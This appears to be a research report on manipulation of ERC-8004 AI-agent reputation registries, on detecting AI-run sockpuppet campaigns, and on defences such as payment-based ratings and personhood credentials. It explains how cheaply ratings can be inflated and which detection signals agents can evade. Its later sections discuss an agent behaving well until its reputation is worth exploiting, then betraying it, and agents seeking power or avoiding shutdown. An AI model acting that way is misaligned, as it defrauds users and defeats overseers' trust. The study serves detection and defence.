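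The contracts remove an agent's payment wallet when its token changes hands, according to the description of the code in Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*. The new owner must prove control of a wallet before registering it. This keeps payments from going to the old owner by mistake, but the agent's ratings stay in place.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes an additional identity that nobody can transfer. An owner could still sell the secret key that controls the wallet, but the buyer would have to trust the seller not to keep a copy. That would make a sale riskier without preventing it, and a good record could still help someone gain influence.

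### Many registrations and few services

For the period from the registry's launch to 13 May 2026, Xiong and colleagues collected records from Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a cheaper network built on Ethereum. They found 173,473 registered agents. About 12,000 of these, or 7%, had a valid description file that listed at least one service. The share was 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base.

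On Ethereum, 53% of the agents had no link to a file. On BSC, most had one, but many of the files were copies. A single description of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent" was used for 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC.

An account can hold thousands of identities without running thousands of agents. One account connected with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different wallets. Reserving an identity before the agent is ready is also legitimate. Still, the number of registrations is a very poor measure of how many agents are available for hire.

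### Reviewers with the same first funder

A new wallet normally can't pay transaction fees until another wallet sends it money. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer to the first wallet that funded it, then to the first wallet that funded that one, and so on. If two reviewers' trails led to the same wallet, the researchers flagged both as coordinated, even if they had posted on different blockchains. The researchers left out money from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and may serve many unrelated people.

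| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Flagged reviewers wrote only about 40% of the feedback on Ethereum, so most rated agents there still had some after those reviewers' feedback was removed. On the other two networks, flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the feedback. Another table in the paper gives slightly different shares of agents left with no feedback (15.5% on Ethereum, 72.3% and 89.4% on the other two), but the pattern is the same.

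The flags are uncertain because Xiong and colleagues had no confirmed record of who owned the wallets. Strangers also often share a funder, since a cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of customers from one ordinary wallet. The paper describes no step for excluding such wallets. If 600 honest reviewers had each bought their first coins from one of ten exchanges, and each exchange paid its customers from a single wallet, the rule would flag practically all 600.

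In some cases, the reviewers' behaviour is better evidence of coordination. On BSC, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 feedback records about 312 agents. That is 74% of all the feedback on the network, and nearly three-quarters of those ratings were exactly 70. Twenty unrelated customers would be very unlikely to rate agents this way.

On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never did anything afterwards. This is probably the clearest example of coordination in the study, but the flagging rule leaves out wallets funded through contracts, so it can miss obvious groups as well as flag innocent people.

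On Base, 770 records included a claimed proof of payment, and 669 of these appear to refer to real payments. The rule flagged 92.6% of the 770, the same share as among records with no evidence of a transaction. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed proof doesn't help show whether feedback is genuine. They may be right, since an operator can pay its own agent. But the shares would also match if the rule flagged genuine feedback as often as fake feedback.

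The percentages are therefore better read as the share of reviewers who have a funding source in common than as the share who cheated. The conclusion that a few operators dominate the feedback is best supported for BSC, where one group wrote most of it.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy average

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that an agent's average score must meet before anyone can rely on it, and argue that scores in the registry currently meet none of them.

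Averaging an agent's ratings is meaningful only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 lets reviewers post almost any number and explain it with a label. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* reproduces examples from the standard in which a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560 are both stored as 560. Averaging only ratings that share a label doesn't always help, because reviewers who used the label "review" scored some agents out of 5 and others out of 100.

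A few dishonest ratings must not be able to move the average very far. The registry accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so one rating is enough to produce any realistic average:

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

Here n is the number of existing ratings, m is their average, τ is the average the attacker wants, and v is the rating the attacker must post. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

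Feedback must come from a real interaction, but the registry doesn't check this. At least 98% of the records on each network had neither a claimed proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, a common system for automatic payments between agents. The others may have used free services or paid another way, so their ratings aren't necessarily fake, but readers have no way to check most of them.

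Finally, manipulating a score must cost more than it can earn. On Base, one rating cost a median of $0.0027, while agents with payments the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times as much. Past income only roughly indicates how much a cheat could steal. The low median suggests that most of these agents were handling too little money to attract cheats, though that could change quickly if people start using them for larger jobs.

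The standard's proposers warned about Sybil attacks, and the registry's averaging function requires callers to list the reviewers whose ratings they want to include. The proposers expected other companies to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Filtering by reviewer could work for an agent that already knows some good reviewers, but an agent that knows none still has to find out whom to trust. Filtering also reduces privacy, because, as *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out, it requires identifying the reviewers.

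### What it costs to go from 70 to 90

Suppose an agent has four ratings with an average of 70, and customers hire only agents with an average of at least 90. The formula gives 5 × 90 − 4 × 70 = 170, so a fifth rating of 170 would raise the agent's average to 90.

Some websites would ignore that rating. Quicknode's explorer, for example, only averages values between 0 and 100. If the attacker can't post anything above 100, the number of ratings needed is

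k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

With n = 4, m = 70 and τ = 90, this is 4 × 20/10, or eight. The 12 ratings would then total 280 + 800 = 1,080, for an average of exactly 90.

Xiong and colleagues report that the median gas cost of a feedback record is $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Eight records would therefore cost about 44 cents on Ethereum, 3.4 cents on BSC and 2.2 cents on Base. The cheapest fake reviewers in the 2018 survey of Google Play workers charged 56 cents per review, or $4.48 for eight.

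The attacker could use one wallet instead of eight, because the registry lets a wallet rate the same agent repeatedly. On Base, one reviewer had posted 1,181 ratings of a single agent. Using eight wallets would look more natural, but the attacker would also have to pay to send money to each.

### Proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard. Some are simple, such as hiding agents that don't work and giving each label a fixed unit and range. They also want one standard label for an overall rating, so that applications don't average revenue with response times.

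The suggested defenses against manipulation are to cap each reviewer's influence and to replace the plain average with a median or an average that ignores extreme values. A median would protect the agent with 1,552 ratings from a single absurd one. It would do much less for a typical agent, since rated agents had an average of only two to seven ratings, depending on the network. If the four ratings in the example were 60, 65, 75 and 80, five ratings of 100 would raise the median to 100, while raising the average to 90 would take eight. With a limit of one rating per wallet, the attacker would need five wallets, which would still be cheap.

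A stronger proposal is to require proof that the reviewer paid the agent before rating it, an idea that ratings based on payment flows take further. The registry would have to verify the payment rather than trust the reviewer's claim. An operator could still pay its own agent from another wallet and keep the money, minus fees. If each payment had to be $1 and the payment service kept 5%, eight ratings would cost 40 cents plus gas. The requirement would make fake feedback more expensive, but it would work best where fees are high or the required payment is too large for most operators to tie up.

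Xiong and colleagues also suggest making reviewers put down a deposit that they lose if somebody successfully disputes their rating. A contributor to the discussion thread had proposed a similar deposit for the agents themselves, which would rise with the value of the jobs they accept. Both plans need somebody to judge disputes fairly. A large deposit would also shut out honest people with little money, just as an entry fee would.

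Finally, the registry could limit the combined influence of reviewers who share a funder. This would have reduced the weight of the 20 wallets on BSC. However, it would also penalise customers who fund their wallets from the same exchange, and an operator who knew about the limit could avoid it by funding each wallet from a different source.

Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after receiving its comments. They don't report what the team said or whether it agreed to change anything. Separately from the study, developers were already revising the validation registry, which could eventually provide better evidence than ratings.

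### Who decided to post the ratings

None of this shows whether people or AI agents chose to manipulate the scores. The blockchain records which wallet posted a rating, but not whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent controls that wallet.

Repeated text suggests that much of the feedback was automatic. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) records a score of 100 for the privacy of an agent on Ethereum on 6 February, with a comment that audited versions of ERC-8004 inspire more confidence. Quicknode lists the same score and comment for a different agent on Base the day before. The comment doesn't mention any work that either agent did. A person could have copied it, or a script could have posted it without any AI.

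*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that most feedback on Ethereum came from ordinary wallets and that registered agents rarely rated one another. This doesn't show that people wrote the feedback, because an AI agent can use an ordinary wallet. The owner of one registered agent advertises it, on RNWY's page *Agent8 Tipper#002*, as finding and evaluating other agents without human intervention. Even if that is accurate, somebody presumably set up the agent to do this.

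It isn't clear that the ratings were meant to inflate scores. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings typically raised the averages of agents that also had unflagged feedback, but on BSC they lowered the typical average by about ten points. An operator might have been attacking competitors, or running a program that gave nearly every agent a 70. Investigators would need an agent's instructions and a log of its actions to find out whether it chose to manipulate a score, and the registry doesn't store either.

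## Which detection signals survive capable AI agents

To cancel a fake vote, a site only needs to know whether the account is independent of whoever benefits. It doesn't need to know whether a person, a script or an AI agent cast the vote. A capable agent greatly changes some of the traces that investigators use to judge independence, but barely changes others.

Much of the newer evidence comes from three experiments with language-model agents. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) let ten agents run a political campaign on a simulated social network. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested older bot detectors on 1,000 AI-run accounts. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) hid AI-written campaigns among real messages from Telegram, a service where channels broadcast to subscribers.

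| Signal | Why it worked | What a capable agent changes | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Busy operators copied phrases | It writes every post afresh | Antonakaki and Ioannidis found copied campaigns by matching text, but not reworded ones | Copied text is a fading clue; similar meaning still exposes loud campaigns |
| Timing | Operators worked in batches or rushed to meet a deadline | It can wait, and keep many schedules | In the same tests, timing was useless once a campaign spread out its posts | Weak unless the operator is in a hurry |
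| Interaction graph | Operators reused accounts, and the accounts supported the same items | It can surround each fake vote with ordinary activity | Qiao and colleagues got 89.9% accuracy from a graph and 50.8% from text | The best public signal, but poor against small or quiet campaigns |
| Device and network traces | Many accounts shared a phone or an address | Very little, since phones still cost money | Phone data exposed 94% of paid app reviewers' devices, before such agents existed | Still useful, mainly to the site itself |
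| Account history | Fake accounts were new or empty | It can build up a good record on many accounts at once | 22 GitHub projects accepted an agent's code within about two weeks | Weak; a sudden change in behaviour is more informative |
| Cost or proof of a transaction | Every fake rating needed a fee or a purchase | Very little, since agents pay the same prices | A rating on Base cost $0.0027, and Amazon's refunded shoppers had real receipts | Only as strong as the sum the operator can't recover |
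| Link to a legal person | Somebody was answerable | It can't create people, but its operator can rent them | Paid reviewers already lend out real accounts | The strictest limit on numbers, and the hardest on honest users |

### Saved labour, saved money and the aim itself

Operators copy text and cast votes in batches to save work, but the scheme doesn't depend on either. A fake review raises an app's rating just as much when its wording is original. Fake votes have to go to whatever the operator wants to promote, so their support converges there however well the operator disguises the rest. If AI agents mainly make labour cheaper, copied text should become a weaker clue, while support for a common beneficiary should stay visible.

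The earlier cases fit this only partly, because the most successful graph methods relied on reused accounts. FairPlay, for app reviews, and StarScout's lockstep test, for GitHub stars, both looked for accounts that had served many customers. If an operator promoted a single app with 50 accounts that had never worked together, the graph would look the same as it would for an app with 50 real fans.

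Reusing accounts also saves money, as it did for the Google Play workers, and an agent can't make their phones cheaper. The distinction between traces of saved labour and traces of the aim therefore omits a third kind, traces of saved money, which should last as long as phones and purchases cost money.

Sockpuppet accounts can also hide their support for a beneficiary among other votes. Suppose 50 accounts each cast 20 votes, only one of which goes to the beneficiary. That vote is 5% of the account's activity, so nothing about the account looks odd. A person would need hours of tedious reading to cast the other 950 votes sensibly, while an agent could do it cheaply. But the beneficiary still has votes from all 50 accounts, so an investigator who starts from the beneficiary and compares its supporters has a better chance of detecting the scheme than one who screens accounts one at a time.

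A campaign that uses fewer accounts or posts less often may also have less influence. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, Xin He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions among 200 agents that imitated Reddit users, then added agents that always argued against the majority. On abortion, adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but adding 40 did. With 80 agents, the effect nearly disappeared when they posted in only one round out of eight. In a separate group of 50, however, one agent whose posts everybody saw raised the share of opponents from 10% to 43%. The participants were all language models, so these thresholds may not apply to real forums. Still, the results suggest that a quiet campaign has less influence unless the site shows its posts to many users.

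### Campaigns run by agents

Orlando and colleagues gave ten campaign agents a candidate to promote and a hashtag to spread among 40 ordinary agents, whose profiles came from real Twitter users. The researchers didn't tell the campaign agents how to coordinate, and in the simplest version they didn't identify the other campaign agents either. Even so, 82% of the campaign agents' re-shares were of one another's posts, compared with about 18% if they had re-shared the other 49 accounts equally.

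When the researchers named the teammates, the figure rose to 96%. Regular strategy discussions did not raise it further (94%), but they led the agents to re-share more of the same posts. The campaign agents' posts were also much more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary agents, on a scale where 1 is identical.

This is good evidence that agents with a shared aim can leave traces without planning to coordinate. But nobody had asked the agents to hide, and ten campaigners are much easier to notice among 50 accounts than among a million.

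A real network of AI-run accounts on Twitter left similar traces in 2023. Botometer, a bot detector whose version at the time predated ChatGPT, gave the accounts human-like scores. Yet they often linked to the same websites, promoted similar hashtags and interacted with one another, according to *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023).

Qiao and colleagues also found that connections between accounts were a better signal than text. They mixed 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with 1,907 real Reddit users. One text-based detector had correctly classified 96% of the accounts in a 2015 collection of Twitter bots, but only 50.8% of the accounts in this mix. Labeling every account human would have scored 66%. The best graph-based detector scored 89.9%.

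That result may overstate how well graph-based detection works. The real users' comments came from an archive, so they couldn't have replied to the bots, which probably made the bots stand out. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested graph-based detectors on agents that formed more human-like networks, and the detectors did much worse. However, those agents were imitating ordinary users and didn't have to support a particular product or person.

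TeleTwin is the clearest test of separate signals because the researchers knew which channels were fake and all the others were real. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels covering the 2025 conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran, then added groups of 5 to 20 fake channels that spread invented rumours among ordinary-looking posts. The table shows how often each detector ranked a fake channel above a real one, where chance would give 50%.

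| What the detector compares | Campaigns that suited it | Harder campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100% | 36–53% |
| Moments of posting | 95–97% | 42–54% |
| Shared words | 86–93% | 74–80% |
| Shared meaning | 100% | 87–94% |

Shared meaning was the detection signal that lasted longest, probably because a campaign can vary its wording and schedule freely but can't change its message much without defeating its purpose. Shared meaning exposed every campaign that pushed its rumour hard, even when half the channels wrote in English and half in Russian.

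The detector did much worse against campaigns that repeated a vague rumour a quarter as often. On average, no more than one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious was fake, despite the 87–94% in the table. To catch eight out of ten fake channels in the hardest case, it also had to flag about 17% of the real ones. With 195 real channels, that would be about 32 false accusations for every eight correct ones.

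The false accusations also fell unevenly. In that hardest case, the detector flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran and none of the eight Israeli ones. These groups are too small for the exact rates to mean much. The likely reason for the difference is that channels relaying the same news agencies resemble one another even when they aren't secretly coordinating, and this applies elsewhere too. A site that lowered its threshold to catch quiet campaigns could therefore end up punishing particular political communities.

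### Honest agents that look coordinated

*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out that detectors of this kind rely on legitimate users usually behaving in somewhat unique ways. Honest AI agents may not behave that way. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran their campaigns in a simulation where a single model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote for 100 ordinary channels as well as the fake ones. Every detector failed. The detector based on shared meaning ranked a fake channel above an ordinary one only about 60% of the time, and catching 80% of the fakes meant flagging more than half of the ordinary channels.

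The fake channels posted more unrelated material than in the earlier test, which diluted the campaign. The larger cause was that the ordinary channels resembled one another. Their typical coordination score was about 40 times that of the real channels, because one model wrote all their posts in response to the same news and in the same style.

In each of two runs, 15 ordinary channels also picked up and repeated the rumours, and the detector wrongly flagged 11 of them. A detector that relies only on similar content can't distinguish a campaign's members from the accounts it has persuaded.

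An online marketplace could face the same problem if thousands of customers used agents built on one model. Agents asked to find an accountant might read the same pages, choose the same firm and praise it in similar words. Agents that interact may also develop shared conventions and biases spontaneously, according to research cited in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026). A fair test would compare suspected agents with others using the same model for similar tasks, just as a fair test of Stack Overflow votes compares them with the posts the voter saw.

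Coordination tests can also fail because of simple design errors. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models began using a small German-language wiki as a message board, and made about 18,000 posts in six weeks. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether different agents edited the same pages at about the same times more often than chance would predict. The first result looked highly significant only because the program had already discarded every pair of edits by a single agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, so the test could not have given any other result.

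After Murtuza corrected the error, the result reversed, and edits close together in time tended to come from the same agent. The timing test missed that the agents were cooperating, but reading their posts revealed it. Nearly a third of the edits contained language used in messages to other agents, such as "relay" and "confirmed", and the people who discovered the wiki had quoted many of them. Reading the posts worked because the agents wrote to one another openly, which an operator hiding a voting ring would avoid.

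Timing may be a better sign than wording of whether a person is prompting an agent. When Moltbook reopened after a 44-hour shutdown, agents with irregular posting rhythms made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 37% overall. *The Moltbook Illusion* attributes this to agents that needed a person to log them in again. The wording of posts was not significantly associated with their rhythm. But a person may prompt one honest agent or fifty sockpuppets, so rhythm is weak evidence of whether accounts are independent.

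### Linking accounts by what people write

Earlier programs for finding Wikipedia sockpuppets worked poorly because each suspect had written so little. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) addresses this by training a separate model for each investigation, starting from a shared model trained on other cases.

Language models can also use what people reveal about their lives to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using 338 Hacker News users who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the names and links from summaries of the users' posts, and an AI agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of the users (67%). About 90% of its guesses were right, and each search cost $1 to $4.

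To search larger collections, Lermen and colleagues divided the work into four steps:

1. A model extracts clues from each account's posts, such as jobs, interests and writing habits.
2. A search program finds the profiles with the most similar clues.
3. A stronger model compares the best candidates in detail.
4. A confidence score determines whether to name a match or give no answer.

With its threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, this method matched 45% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older method. But it found only 2.8% of matches when linking the same people's accounts across different film communities on Reddit, a task closer to finding sockpuppets.

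Linking accounts would also be harder on a real site. The Hacker News users had published their identities, so they were probably less careful than somebody with a secret. Most of the tests also assumed that every account had a match, but most people have only one account, and each of those accounts could be falsely linked to another. Wikipedia requires investigators to have behavioural evidence before they check private data, which would be a sensible limit here too.

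AI agents may be harder to link than people. When people try to disguise their writing, minor edits may leave the style recognisable and heavy rewriting can damage the meaning, according to *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026). An agent writing for an invented person has no original style to disguise, and no job or home town to mention by accident. Lermen and colleagues tested only human authors.

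The technique could therefore expose an honest person with two accounts more reliably than an operator with fifty agents. Somebody may discuss their work under one name and an illness under another, without voting twice or deceiving anyone. Lermen and colleagues point out that skilled investigators could already use the same clues but rarely had the time. A search costs a few dollars, so a stalker or an employer can afford one, not just a site's moderators.

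### Ratings that follow the money

Another approach limits what fake accounts can achieve without trying to remove them. Ramji and colleagues designed Anduin, a system that uses past payments to rate services that AI agents can buy. They did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, a digital dollar that dominates these payments, so the company stands to gain if agents can trade safely with strangers.

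Suppose a buyer has spent $40 on a translation service and is considering an unfamiliar transcription service. Anduin looks for other customers of the translation service who have also paid the transcription service. Each such customer completes a chain that runs from the buyer to the translation service, then to that customer, then to the transcription service. A chain can carry no more than its smallest payment. In the simplest version of Anduin, the transcription service's rating is the largest amount of money that could flow through all the chains at once.

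Now suppose a fraudster owns the transcription service and creates 1,000 fake customers, each of which pays it $100. Apart from fees, this costs nothing, because the fraudster gets the money back. But to form chains, the fakes must also pay the translation service, which keeps what it receives. If they pay it $5 in total, the rating is

min($40, $5, $100,000) = $5

A single fake customer that had paid the translation service $5 could have produced the same rating, and splitting that $5 among a million fakes would not raise it. An honest competitor rated $12 would rank higher. If Anduin counted shared customers instead, the fraudster would score 1,000.

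More generally,

rating ≤ m = Σ w(f, p)

where the sum covers every payment w from a fake customer f to a service p that the buyer already uses. The cap holds because every chain to the fraudster's service has to pass through one of those payments. Anduin has three versions, which combine the chains differently, and Ramji and colleagues proved the cap for all of them.

The proof assumes that the fraudster controls none of the services the buyer already uses. Otherwise the fakes could pay one of those services and the fraudster would get the money back. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the fraudster's service. A service that does good work for a year will have honest customers, so the cap no longer limits its rating.

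Ramji and colleagues tested Anduin on 66.1 million payments from March to August 2026, worth only $6.1 million in total. They used 90 days of payments to predict which new service each of 813 buyers would pay next, from an average of 381 candidates. The version they judged best ranked the right service first for 22.8% of buyers, and counting shared customers did about as well (23.2%).

Anduin was much more expensive to cheat than a rating that just counted shared customers. In a simulated attack, putting a fake service first for all 813 buyers cost $8,259 under Anduin and $358 under the simpler rating. But a fraudster may want to target only one rich buyer. The biggest spender had paid out $12,612, and reaching the top of that buyer's list cost $291. The cap makes fake support cost money, but fraud may still be profitable.

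The test is also limited because it measured which services buyers chose, not whether those services did good work. The 813 buyers were fewer than 1% of the buyers in the 90-day record, because few others came back and tried an established service that was new to them. A new buyer gets no ratings from Anduin, and a new service has none until a suitable customer tries it, so honest newcomers again bear part of the burden of stopping fakes.

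*AgentValve* applies a similar idea to payments. Each link between two agents has a limit on how much one trusts the other, and a payment goes through only if the limits along a route can cover it. In the paper's example, honest agents have two links to a fraudster, each with a limit of 10. The fraudster can create fake agents and set limits of 1,000 between them, but the honest agents never have more than 20 at risk.

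Each payment reserves part of the limit until the buyer gives feedback. Good feedback releases the reserved amount and increases the buyer's trust in the seller. Bad feedback removes the reserved amount permanently, so the fraudster can't use it to cheat somebody else.

In tests of AgentValve with up to 10,000 fake agents, the amount at risk stayed within its limit. Approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which might be reasonable for a $50 job but is far too much for most of the payments in Anduin's data, where the median was one cent. Somebody also has to choose a set of honest agents to start the network. Good feedback raises an agent's limit, so a fraudster can earn a larger one by doing good work first.

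### One credential per person

Payment records don't help with forum votes or GitHub stars, because casting one involves no payment. A site could instead limit how many accounts each person controls. Identity binding ties an account or agent to a verified person or company that is answerable for it. A proof-of-personhood credential shows only that the holder is a real person who has not already received one, ideally without revealing who they are. The certificates that Friedman and Resnick proposed in 1999 would have worked much the same way.

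If a site allowed one vote per credential, someone with 1,000 agents but only one credential would get one vote. A victim of fraud might still not know whom to sue, though. A company registration gives the victim a name, but one person can register several companies.

The site has to count the people behind agents, so that five agents with one owner count as one opinion. That requires a standard way to show who is responsible for each agent. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. Ramji and colleagues add that identity standards designed for people work poorly for software, and that a credential certifies who somebody is but not the quality of their service.

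Privacy is an obvious objection. An issuer has to check documents, faces or something else that distinguishes people, and a leak could expose everyone who applied. Even if cryptography stops a site from learning which person holds a credential, the site can still ask for a name. Mistakes would also be harder to escape if every new account needed the same permanent credential, because somebody wrongly suspended for taking part in a voting ring could never start again.

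Any such check would also exclude some honest people, such as refugees without passports or people who share a phone. If 2% of honest applicants couldn't get a credential, a site would turn away 20,000 of every million, and perhaps a larger share of those who most need a pseudonym. Wikipedia would have to give up much of its openness to adopt one of these checks.

The credentials might not stop a determined operator, because people can rent them out, much as people already post paid reviews from their own accounts on Google Play and Amazon. Renting one out would risk a permanent ban, but that matters little to someone who never uses the site.

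Even so, renting credentials would cost more than passing the current checks. Phone verification for 1,000 fake accounts costs about $260 at the average US price that the University of Cambridge found. If people charged $20 to rent out a credential, 1,000 of them would cost $20,000. That price might end most buying of GitHub stars, but a political campaign or a large company could still afford it.

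A site could limit the harm to honest users by requiring credentials only where fake support does the most damage, such as in moderator elections, and letting anyone read and post without them. But limiting each person to one account wouldn't stop an operator who may need only a single account, like the operator behind Jia Tan.

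## Whether accumulated reputation could become a means to power

The operator behind Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust and then used it to plant a backdoor. An AI agent could in principle do the same without anybody asking it to. The argument that one might has five steps:

1. A good reputation gives an agent options that a stranger lacks, such as privileges on a site, access to code, paying customers and readers who believe it.
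2. Those options help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would have a reason to want them.
3. An agent can gain reputation cheaply and in many places at once.
4. It can then keep the reputation, spend it on a single betrayal or transfer it to somebody else.
5. By the time anybody notices the betrayal, it is too late to correct.

If all five steps hold, an agent whose goals conflict with its developers' would do best to behave well until its reputation was worth exploiting. People could then infer little from its good record about what it would do next.

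The first step is the easiest to support. A Stack Overflow member with 10,000 points can vote to delete other people's questions, and Jia Tan's record brought the power to publish software for a great many servers. The second privilege is far greater than the first. On most sites a high score brings only a little more influence, and only over that site, so the danger depends mainly on what the people who trust an agent let it access.

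### Whether reputation helps with almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to sell shoes could both do more with more money, and both would fail if somebody switched them off too early. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI think power is such a means, so an agent might seek it whatever its final goal.

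Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives this idea qualified support. Tarsney represents ignorance about a future agent's goals by drawing its preferences at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. The agent always chooses the option with the best expected result. One position gives it more power than another if it offers every set of probabilities over outcomes that the other offers, and at least one more. Tarsney proved that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

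A small case shows why. Suppose one position lets the agent bring about A or B, and another lets it bring about A, B or C. C is the agent's favourite one time in three, and it then takes the second position. Otherwise the two positions are equally good and it picks one at random. The probability that it takes the second position is

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

A reputation that took no effort to build would fit this case, because an account with 10,000 points can do everything a new account can do and more. But reputation usually takes work, and even a tiny amount changes the result. An agent that has to work to reach the second position will do so only if C is its favourite, so the probability drops from 2/3 to at most 1/3.

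Tarsney has a stronger result for resources that improve an agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Almost every agent would choose such a resource, even at some sacrifice or risk. Tarsney gives money, energy and computing power as approximate examples. Reputation is less general than these. The trust of Linux developers would be very useful to an agent that wanted access to servers but almost useless to one that wanted to raise the price of wheat. Reputation is most like money when it brings in paying customers.

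Most real choices also involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals would prefer. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants the power to avoid a few bad ones, while an agent that cares about one rare outcome wants the power to make it more likely. Building a reputation involves such a trade-off because it takes time and attracts attention.

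Tarsney expects the theory to predict most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. It may predict relatively little in a world of many competing parties. No reputation on the sites in these cases gives its holder close to absolute power, so Tarsney's results give only weak support to the second step.

### Useful is not the same as wanted

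In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that power would help with many goals, but argues that this doesn't mean agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad would find money useful for many goals but wouldn't rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An AI agent may also have several goals that restrain one another.

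As an illustration, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Turner and colleagues that, for most possible goals, an agent does at least as well by keeping its options open, and so by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there and stay. Either adding Dreamland solves the problem, or the number of options is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The same applies to reputation, since a website could offer a hundred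 badges that unlock nothing without giving an agent any more reason to collect them.

The bank robbery example is a good reply to the claim that most agents would betray the people who trust them, but a weaker reply to the claim that they would gather reputation in the first place. Thorstad points out that most people pursue some money, such as a monthly salary. Collecting good reviews is just as innocent, so an agent's scruples wouldn't prevent it. A well-meaning agent and a treacherous one could both fix bugs for two years, and their records would look the same until the treacherous one misused its access. Thorstad is also mainly attacking an argument about the disempowerment of humanity, but an agent could do serious harm short of that with the passwords to one popular program.

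### How fast an agent can earn trust

The third step depends on who awards the reputation. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes "speed washing", in which an agent completes many small, low-risk jobs within hours and then uses the record to win one job that is worth stealing from. This looks feasible wherever software awards the reputation and nobody checks the jobs. On the ERC-8004 registry, for example, a rating can cost about a quarter of a cent.

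When people decide which accounts to trust, their reviewing time limits how quickly an account can earn that trust. Kai Gritun partly avoided this limit by spreading its changes over many projects. The limit will weaken if maintainers hand more of the reviewing to agents.

An agent may also accumulate standing without seeking it. Reid and colleagues describe "reputation capture", in which a good record brings in business and that business adds to the record. Suppose two equally good translation agents have 11 and 10 good reviews, and every buyer chooses the one with more. If each buyer leaves a good review, the count after another 100 jobs is 111 to 10. A better translator that arrives later gets no work, because it starts with no reviews.

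Gatta and colleagues build the same loop into their model of markets for AI agents. The loop doesn't require either agent in the translation example to seek power. Customers may still come to depend on the winner, making that agent harder to remove if it starts to misbehave. A marketplace could reduce the problem by sending some buyers to newcomers, though those buyers would risk getting a bad job.

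### When it pays to keep a reputation and when to spend it

Gatta and colleagues also ask when an agent with a good reputation should cheat. In their model, the amount of business an agent gets depends on its score and on how much evidence supports that score. In each round, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money its customers have entrusted to it. If it steals, it either continues with a damaged reputation or starts again under a new identity. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much the next round's profit counts in the current one.

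Suppose honest work earns 10 a round and the discount factor is 0.9. The next round's profit is then worth 9 today, the one after that 8.1, and so on. An agent that loses all its future rounds loses

9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90

If a new identity regains the same standing after two rounds without profit, the agent loses only

9 + 8.1 = 17.1

A fraud that brings in 50 more than an honest round would be unprofitable in the first case and profitable in the second. The agent could also repeat it. Stealing 60 every third round is worth about 221 today, compared with 100 for working honestly every round. If rebuilding its reputation took twenty rounds, each fraud would cost the agent about 79 in lost profit, more than the 50 it gained.

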